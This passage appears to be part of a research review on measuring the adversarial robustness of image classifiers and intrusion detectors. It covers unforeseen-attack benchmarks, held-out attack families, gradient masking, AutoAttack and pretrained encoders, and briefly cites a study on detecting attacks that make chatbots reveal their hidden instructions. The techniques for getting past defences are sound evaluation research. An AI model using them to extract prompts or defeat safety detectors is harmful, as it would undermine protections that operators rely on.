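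UAR(A, M) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the model's robust accuracy at radius εₖ, and ATA is the robust accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves at the same radius. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the six ATA values were 91.0, 87.8, 81.6, 71.3, 46.5 and 23.1, which sum to 401.3. A model with accuracies of 80, 60, 30, 10, 0 and 0 would score 100 × 180/401.3, or about 45. OpenAI explained in a post about the metric that a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence designed with advance knowledge of the attack.

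The revision uses a simpler score, the average robust accuracy over the eight attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, f)

Each attack has a low, a medium and a high radius, and the main score, UA2, uses the medium one. Unlike UAR, UA2 doesn't adjust for how hard each attack is to resist. To check that the attacked images were still recognisable, Kaufmann and colleagues had people label both clean and attacked images. The labels were correct for 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones.

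The revised benchmark also shows how misleading random damage can be. Its scores for three versions of one network, ResNet-50, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with random controls | Accuracy with optimised controls (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks (8/255) | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks (radius 5) | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

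The ordinary network ranks first on random damage and last on optimised attacks. Adversarial training helped against new kinds of attack, but accuracy on them is still low. Training harder on one kind of attack can also make a model less robust to others. In the 2019 experiments, raising the ℓ∞ training radius beyond 8/255 improved the score on ℓ∞ attacks but lowered the average score on the others.

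The best model Kaufmann and colleagues tested in 2023 was DINOv2, a large self-supervised network with no adversarial training, which had a UA2 of 27.7%. This result supports claim A only if the attacks were strong enough, and they may not have been. DINOv2's accuracy was 15.3% under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but 0.0% under two of AutoAttack's component attacks. The same change of attack lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight main attacks also use PGD, so they may overstate DINOv2's robustness in the same way.

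They also compared two generations of a network called ConvNeXt. At 198 million weights, UA2 was 10.6% for the first and 19.1% for the second, which added both self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

### Defining an unforeseen adversary

Dai and colleagues' 2022 paper formally defines an unforeseen adversary. A threat model N assigns each image x a set N(x) of allowed inputs, including x itself. The developer trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker uses a target threat model T. The adversary is unforeseen if S(x) is a strict subset of T(x) for almost every image, so that the attacker can use every input that training covered and others as well. If T allows only inputs that S also allows, the adversary is foreseen, even if its method is new.

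Under this definition, an attacker limited to ℓ2 changes of 0.5 is neither foreseen nor unforeseen by a model trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, because neither set of changes contains the other. The paper therefore gives its attackers the source attack as well as the new one. The definition also weakens some earlier claims. One well-known defence trains on changes limited by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. Dai and colleagues note that these changes already included a large part of the attacks later used to test the defence as "unforeseen".

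They then ask how much worse the target attack can be. Their answer uses what they call variation, the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here h is the part of the network that computes features. If L_N is the average worst-case loss under threat model N, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

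where ρ and σ play the same roles as C and ‖W‖ in Nern and colleagues' bound. The same argument applies here, because the worst loss under S is at least the loss on the clean image.

The developer doesn't know T, so they can't use the bound directly in training. The paper therefore assumes that there is an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)), and that s shrinks to zero as its input does. If such an s exists, reducing variation under the known attack also lowers the bound for the unknown one. Dai and colleagues prove that it exists for linear features and norm-limited attacks, as long as the features don't stretch some directions far more than others. For neural networks they have only measurements, which are consistent with a straight-line s.

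Training without attacks is an exception. S(x) then contains only x, so the variation under S is zero for every network, including very fragile ones. Without further restrictions on the network, no s can exist. The bound therefore does not support claim A, because clean pretraining by itself gives no information about variation under an attack.

The theory suggests adding variation to the adversarial training objective:

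min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and PGD finds the two inputs x′ and x″ by moving both at once. On the CIFAR-10 model above, the penalty had these effects:

| Attacks allowed | Without penalty | With penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255 (used in training) | 47.5% | 48.8% |
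| ℓ∞ up to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255, or ℓ2 up to 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255, or warping | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All of these, or recolouring | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped most against warping and not at all against the ℓ2 attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may poorly predict losses under unforeseen attacks.

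*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) takes a broader view, in which the attacker need not be able to do everything that training covered. It compares the attacks the developer knows about with those the model will face, and distinguishes full, partial and no knowledge. The benchmark tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like UAR, its main score divides a model's accuracy on each attack by roughly the best accuracy any model can reach on it. Average scores had improved over the years, but every model did worse than random guessing on its worst attack, and the best of them got 3.3%.

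### Held-out attack families

Security detectors face a larger change than image classifiers do when an attack is new. An attack on an image classifier still starts from an ordinary image, such as a photograph of a dog, but a port scan, which probes a machine for open connections, may not resemble a password-guessing attack at all. To simulate a new family of attacks, researchers train a detector on all the known families except one and then test it on that one.

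*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compared detection of held-out attack families with robustness to small changes in known attacks. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and held-out families only as a check. The alterations barely affected detection, but the detectors missed most attacks in some held-out families, so Zaro made this mismatch the subject of the study.

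The data were 1.7 million records of network connections, each described by 82 numbers such as packet sizes and timings. Six attack families had enough records to use. Zaro trained four detectors: a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a small transformer (FT-Transformer). Zaro set each detector's alarm threshold with the aim of flagging 1% of harmless connections, and repeated every run with five random seeds, which changed the data samples and the initial weights.

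For the robustness test, an attacker could alter the 42 numbers that depend mainly on its own traffic. At the largest radius in the main comparison, the attacker could roughly double a typical number. The table gives each detector's detection rate under the strongest of several attacks, followed by its rates on attack families absent from training. The average covers all six families, including botnet and web attacks, which have no columns of their own because they had few test records and their results varied widely.

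| Detector | Altered known attacks | Held-out families, average | Denial of service (DoS) | Distributed DoS | Port scan | Password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 98.8% | 100% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 100% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 100% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 3.8% | 100% | 6.9% | 2.3% |

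The gap between the first two columns ranged from 24 to 72 percentage points and was positive for every detector in every seed. Comparing robustness also didn't reveal the best detector, since the random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, but the random forest caught almost twice as many attacks from held-out families.

For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro also ran an exact method that either finds a successful alteration or proves that none exists. It proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled attacks could not escape either detector within the allowed changes, so a weak search can't explain the gap for these detectors. No such proof exists for the neural networks, so their robustness may be overstated. Their scores also depend on the radius. At a radius two and a half times as large, the 1D-CNN detected only 18.7% of altered attacks, below its average on held-out families.

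Other changes to the experiment left the gap in place. Most altered records were internally inconsistent, for example with a data rate that didn't match the number of bytes and the duration, but correcting this made little difference. The three detectors Zaro retrained also showed large gaps when tested on later traffic than their training data. On a second dataset, with three seeds, the gaps were 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the 1D-CNN. Two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic caught even fewer attacks, 10.5% and 4.6% on average.

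The choice of score and seed can hide these failures. AUROC, a common score, is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless record. XGBoost scored 0.949 out of 1 on held-out port scans but caught only 10% of them, because it rated the most unusual 1% of harmless traffic as more suspicious than the rest of the scans. The random forest caught more than 80% of held-out port scans with two seeds and about 25% with the other three.

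None of the four detectors was pretrained, and Zaro didn't try adversarial training, so the study is relevant to how to test for protection against new attacks but doesn't show whether pretraining provides it. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), adversarially training malware detectors against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise, an attack that uses a tree search, and training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD.

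Held-out families aren't always hard to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out, in turn, each of four families of attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms. This may be because all four families have the same goal and so resemble each other. Zaro suggests a similar explanation for why every detector caught distributed denial of service when ordinary denial of service was still in the training data.

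The number of training examples also matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), on software that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, found accuracy 19 to 23 points lower on new attacks than on familiar ones. The failures were concentrated in families that were absent from training or extremely rare in it. A detector may learn little about a family from a few training examples, even though that family technically counts as seen.

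### How test attacks leak into development

A developer can tune a model against an attack without training on it. Suppose a team trains only on ℓ∞ attacks, saves 100 versions of the network during training and keeps the one with the best robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks. MultiRobustBench's definition counts any attack that guides the choice of model as known to the developer, so the ℓ2 attacks are known here. The same applies to an attack used to set the learning rate, the length of training or a detector's alarm threshold.

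*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) avoids the threshold problem by tuning only on harmless prompts and the remaining attack families. If a detector is built on a language model, the held-out family can also leak through the worked examples in its prompt. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) removes the held-out family from those examples too. It also holds out harmless records from the computers on which the held-out attacks ran, so a detector can't do well just by recognising the computer.

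Attacks from different families may also share a source or a subject. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore holds out entire datasets of malicious prompts and compares the results with those from holding out attack categories. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests on new attacks, new content and both together, which helps show whether the attack or the content causes a failure.

Data augmentation can unintentionally expose a model to the kind of change an attack uses. If training randomly blurs some images, a blur attack is no longer a new kind of change, although the worst-case blur may still be new. Contrastive pretraining commonly recolours images, so a recolouring attack is a poor test of whether the learned features resist changes they were never trained to ignore.

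A whole research field can adapt to a public test in the same way. The leaderboard in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences by their results under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues worried that new defences would overadapt to AutoAttack, so they invited outside researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

Pretraining on web data makes it hard to establish that an attack is unseen. Three of the encoders in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* were pretrained on images and captions from versions of LAION, a dataset collected from the web. Such a dataset is bound to contain snowy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. It can't contain a white-box attack computed later against the finished model, but it can contain the same kind of change. The problem is more direct for text, because people publish malicious prompts word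 for word, and a language model may train on the exact prompts later used to test it.

Checking for such overlap is difficult even with a known list of test items. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) studied StarCoder, a code-writing model whose training data included at least 108 problems from a programming benchmark. A method for detecting training examples from the model's behaviour found only 65% to 69% of them. It would presumably miss about a third of leaked items elsewhere too, so failing to detect a test attack doesn't prove that it was absent from pretraining. An attack invented after the pretraining data was collected is a safer choice, unless it is a small variation on an older one.

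## How strong must the test attacks be, and why test a range of strengths?

A test with an unseen attack can still mislead if the attack is weak. An attack that searches poorly for a model's weaknesses can overstate its robust accuracy, and by much more for one model than for another. A pretrained model could then score higher than a model trained from scratch only because its weaknesses are harder to find.

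A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) attacked an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. A well-known earlier attack needed a median ℓ2 change of 3.24 to fool the classifier, but the paper's new attack needed only 1.15.

### Gradient masking

Under gradient masking, the gradient that PGD follows gives no useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which a defence's design can cause this, and a way round each:

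- The model contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs this step normally, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can often treat it as if it did nothing.
- The model makes random choices, so a single gradient may point the wrong way. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
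- The model processes the image in a long loop, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through it. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these, tested without any added adversarial training, and to 55% for the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

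Masking can also happen unintentionally. Suppose a model has two classes, and the correct class's score is 5 higher than the other's. The model then gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when the gradient is small, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the image unchanged. A linear head on a frozen encoder could end up with very large scores and mask its gradient in this way.

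Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The practice was rare in 2017 and almost universal by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen of the recently published defences they chose, using only known techniques. Nearly all of these defences had passed an adaptive test by their designers. Many of the designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering what they would have to change for theirs. Others had maximised a loss that could rise without bringing the model closer to a wrong answer.

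One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the model's scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless as a guide. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen, and that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing.

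Gradient masking still occurs. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews recent work on robustness testing, describes two newer cases. Some settings of the TRADES training method cause masking and inflate the measured robustness. Defences that clean each image with a diffusion model have also produced incorrect gradients, which weakened the attacks used to test them.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that didn't depend on how well, or how willingly, researchers tune attacks against their own defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they propose AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

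The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can stall the search. APGD starts with a step size of twice the attack radius and checks progress at set points. In a 100-step run, the first three checks are at steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

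The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write z for the model's class scores, with z₍₁₎ the largest and z₍₃₎ the third largest:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

If the correct class scores 6 and the others score 4 and 1, the DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so large scores can't hide the gradient as described above. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. In comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, aiming at particular classes lowered robust accuracy by up to 12 points more than accepting any wrong answer, and it gave the lower accuracy on 35 of the 36 models.

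The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than maximizing the loss within a fixed radius. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. Their settings are the same for every model, dataset and norm, so researchers don't have to tune them. The table shows Croce and Hein's results, in percentages, for three CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255.

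| Model | Clean | Robust accuracy its designers reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Model with very large class scores | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks agree closely and beat the gradient-free attack, as they should. On the second, the cross-entropy attack barely works. On k-winners-take-all, FAB fails on every image and the gradient-free attack does best by a wide margin, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

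AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Hendrycks and colleagues' pretrained and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell relatively little, from a reported 57.4% to 54.9%, so an easy test doesn't explain its lead over standard adversarial training.

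Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists the best-known accuracy for each model beside its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Sweeping over radius and effort

An attack sweep measures robust accuracy over a range of radii and levels of search effort. The radius is part of the threat model. Search effort is the number of steps, random restarts or queries the attacker uses at a given radius. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, recommend plotting a curve of robust accuracy against each.

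The two curves have different uses because a larger radius represents a more powerful attacker, while extra effort at the same radius only makes the measurement more accurate. Dong and colleagues call a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps more resistant than one that falls to zero after ten. That difference may matter against a black-box attacker who pays for every query. It matters little against a white-box attacker, since Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which someone could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

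In an invented example, a team compares a pretrained model with one trained from random weights. Both then get the same adversarial training. A strong attack gives these robust accuracies:

| ℓ∞ radius | Pretrained | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 92% | 84% |
| 2/255 | 84% | 76% |
| 4/255 | 70% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 38% | 48% |
| 12/255 | 12% | 29% |
| 16/255 | 2% | 14% |

Testing only at 4/255 would suggest that pretraining improves robustness by three points, while testing only at 8/255 would suggest that it reduces robustness by ten. Both figures are correct, but it takes both to show that the pretrained model is more accurate under very small changes and less accurate under larger ones. Even at 4/255, its lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. It still correctly classifies 76% of the images it got right before the attack (70 out of 92), compared with 80% (67 out of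 84) for the other model.

The average over the five nonzero radii is 41.2% for the pretrained model and 46.8% for the other model. This average depends on which radii the team includes, and the pretrained model would have the higher average if the team used only the two smallest.

Effort can reverse the ranking too. Suppose the team had tested at 8/255 with different searches:

| Search at 8/255 | Pretrained | From random weights |
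|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 55% | 50% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46% | 49% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 39% | 48% |
| All of these, a second loss and a gradient-free attack | 38% | 48% |

With ten attack steps, the pretrained model appears to lead by five points. Attacks with more steps show that its weaknesses were more common than the other model's but harder to find.

The ranking of real models can also change with attack strength. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to the groups' use of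 different radii, and instead reports accuracy curves across a range of radii for 55 ImageNet models.

### Checks that a sweep makes possible

Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues describe warning signs that a tester can look for in the results:

- Accuracy should never rise with the radius, and it should fall to zero once the radius is large enough. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The model has to give all the grey squares the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. A higher figure proves that the search failed.
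- Doubling the number of steps should change little. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, on individual images as well as on average. If 100,000 random changes within the radius include a successful one, the gradient-based search should have found one too.
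- The same attack should defeat an undefended model almost completely. If it doesn't, the attack probably contains a mistake.

The last check is especially useful for studies of pretraining because they usually include an ordinary supervised model for comparison. If that model keeps 30% accuracy at 8/255, the attack is too weak to support any conclusion about the pretrained one. Some of Kim and colleagues' published figures for adversarial pretraining fail such checks.

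Passing the second check doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps, well short of the highest loss that APGD reaches. Doubling the steps then changes nothing, even though a stronger attack would find more errors. The tester should therefore also vary the step size, the loss and the type of attack.

Even a model that passes every check may have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat the five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise. Failing a check does show that something is wrong with the measurement, but each pass removes only one particular reason for doubt.

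When combining attacks, the tester should take the worst result for each image before averaging. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, each gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both can fool the model on every image.

### Minimum-norm attacks

Running a full attack at each radius is expensive. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, AutoAttack runs at several radii on 1,024 images per model. A minimum-norm attack avoids the repetition by looking for the smallest change that makes the model wrong on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change found for image x, then for a test set of n images

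robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / n

An image that the model already gets wrong has d(x) = 0. Suppose five images have d(x) values of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, so a single run gives the whole curve.

As with PGD, the result can overstate robustness but not understate it, apart from chance error from the limited number of images. A tester can run several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image. Each extra attack then either lowers the curve or leaves it unchanged.

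*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) builds attack ensembles on this principle. It starts with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD, and adds random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. The attacks cover the ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms. The ℓ0 norm limits how many pixel values may change, but not how far each one may change.

To judge an ensemble, they first ran every attack and kept the smallest change for each image. This gives the lowest curve that the whole collection can produce. With a₀ for clean accuracy, ε₀ for the radius where this lowest curve reaches zero, A for the area under the ensemble's curve up to ε₀, and A* for the area under the lowest curve, the score is

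(a₀ε₀ − A) / (a₀ε₀ − A*)

If clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 20/255, then a₀ε₀ is 16 in units of 1/255. If A* is 6 and A is 6.2, the ensemble scores (16 − 6.2)/(16 − 6), or 98%. A procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per query, until it reaches the query limit. The limits were 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass counted as one query.

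Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to design the ensembles and 13 others to test them. The models were for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and each test used 1,000 images. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard radius | Average robust accuracy at that radius, relative to AutoAttack |
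|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new ensembles have a clear advantage for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks at the usual radius, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger, and it needed at most about 6,700 queries. The whole-curve comparison is less exact because AutoAttack's curves come from ten radii per model, joined by straight lines.

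The curves also show that published rankings are unstable. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack at different radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞ attacks. Rankings also changed with the norm. Ranked by area under the curve, the best CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ attacks, which had trained on such attacks, came 14th against ℓ1 and 16th against ℓ2. A model's rank on a seen attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on an unseen one.

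A high score for an ensemble shows only that it comes close to the best of these seven attacks. All of them use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks can't reliably test models with masked gradients. A tester should therefore add a gradient-free attack such as Square.

### What changes for pretrained models

An attacker can target a pretrained classifier's encoder alone or the encoder and head together. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) call these task-agnostic and task-specific attacks in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. A task-agnostic attack moves the encoder's representation as far as possible from its original position and needs no knowledge of the head. A task-specific attack tries to change the classifier's final answer.

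Attacking the encoder and attacking through the head are different tests because some movements of the representation don't change the head's answer. Suppose an encoder gives a picture of a dog the representation (2, 0), and the head answers "dog" whenever the first number is positive. An attack on the encoder might move the representation to (2, 5), which is a large movement, but the answer is still "dog". An attack through the head might only be able to move it to (−1, 0), which is a smaller movement but produces a wrong answer.

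Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They tested DINO, a self-supervised encoder, and a version of it trained further, without labels, to resist attacks on its representations. They froze each encoder, added a linear head and ran both kinds of attack for 20 steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

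| Test images | Encoder | Clean | Attack on encoder alone | Attack through encoder and head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained to resist attacks | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| STL10 | Ordinary | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| STL10 | Trained to resist attacks | 97% | 83% | 23% |

On CIFAR-10, the encoder looks well defended against the first attack but has almost no defence against the second. The 73% also comes from a kind of attack the encoder had trained against. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that protection was better on STL10 because its images come from ImageNet, which they had used for the extra training. The ordinary encoder fails both tests, so its results don't show how much the two attacks differ in strength.

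To support a claim about a classifier's robustness, the tester therefore needs to attack the whole classifier, including any resizing or other processing before the encoder. The tester should also compute a new attack for each model. Reusing images that fooled a supervised model would favour the self-supervised one, since Li and colleagues found that such attacks transfer poorly.

The attack on the encoder alone is still worth reporting separately because it represents someone who has downloaded a public encoder but doesn't know what a company has built on it. Pulfer and colleagues found that a single image altered in this way can disrupt several tasks at once, whereas an attack designed for one task does the most damage to that task and transfers less well to others. They express the encoder attack's damage as a percentage of the task-specific attack's. If the task-specific attack lowers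 accuracy from 90% to 10% and the encoder attack lowers it from 90% to 30%, the encoder attack is 75% as effective.

Some classifiers also make random choices at test time, for example by adding noise to the image or cropping it at random. The attacker then needs the average gradient over those choices, which they can estimate from n random draws r₁, …, rₙ:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(x; rᵢ), y)

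Croce and Hein tested randomised defences using 20 draws per step and averaged the results over five runs. In all nine tests, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choices and checking that the attack succeeds, because a failure at that stage points to a fault in the attack.

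Gradient-free attacks are a poor check on models that give random answers, because the randomness also disrupts a search that relies on queries. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise inside the network. At 8/255, it kept 79.7% accuracy under one query-based attack, close to its clean accuracy of 86.1%, but only 23.5% under a white-box attack that averaged over the noise.

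## Does ordinary pretraining protect a classifier by itself?

Ordinary pretraining does not protect a classifier against a strong white-box attack. Chen and colleagues measured zero robust accuracy after clean pretraining, Kim and colleagues measured nearly zero for the contrastive method SimCLR, and Kowalczuk and colleagues measured 0% for an ordinary DINO encoder. The weaker version of claim A, that a self-supervised encoder loses less accuracy than a supervised one under the same attack, is harder to settle. Çağatan and colleagues have published the most detailed comparison of the two.

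### Seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one

The comparison uses publicly released ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The seven self-supervised methods date from 2020 to 2022. SimCLR and MoCoV3 are contrastive. BYOL and DINO train one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. SwAV groups images into clusters and trains the network to assign two altered copies of an image to the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg also match the representations of altered copies, while reducing redundancy among the numbers in the representation.

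Çağatan and colleagues ran 34 attacks on each ImageNet classifier. In 18 of them, the attacker computes a separate change for every image. The other 16 are universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to all images. None of the eight encoders had trained on any attack, so all 34 were unseen.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The last two columns show accuracy under 40-step PGD attacks at two ℓ∞ radii, presumably in units of 1/255.

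| Encoder | Clean | Average over 34 attacks | Share of clean accuracy lost | PGD, radius 0.25 | PGD, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 46% | 42.6 | 0.8 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 48% | 39.8 | 0.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 48% | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 49% | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 55% | 35.4 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 55% | 25.9 | 0.1 |
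| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 57% | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 53% | 26.8 | 0.2 |

On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised encoders that Çağatan and colleagues tested have higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised one, and three have lower. In their list of findings, they write that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust than supervised ones, but the "generally" in their abstract is closer to the data.

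The ranking changes slightly if the models are compared by the share of clean accuracy they lose. SimCLR has the lowest accuracy under attack, but it also has the lowest clean accuracy, so it loses a slightly smaller share than the supervised model. DINO loses almost the same share as the supervised model, and SwAV does worse than the supervised model on both measures. Someone who deploys a classifier will mostly care how often it is right under attack. The share lost is a better measure of how fragile the features are, but it can make a poor model look robust. For example, a classifier that labels every ImageNet picture "goldfish" loses no accuracy under attack because it is right 0.1% of the time either way.

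### Why the choice of attacks matters

An average over 34 attacks mixes very weak attacks with very strong ones. Four of the attacks, including one that changes a single pixel, left every model with between 63% and 75% accuracy, so a model's score on them mostly reflects its clean accuracy. Two others left every model at 0.2% or less, but they are minimum-norm attacks with no fixed radius, so their success doesn't show how large a change they needed. PGD at radius 1, which limits the size of the change, left every model at 1.2% or less.

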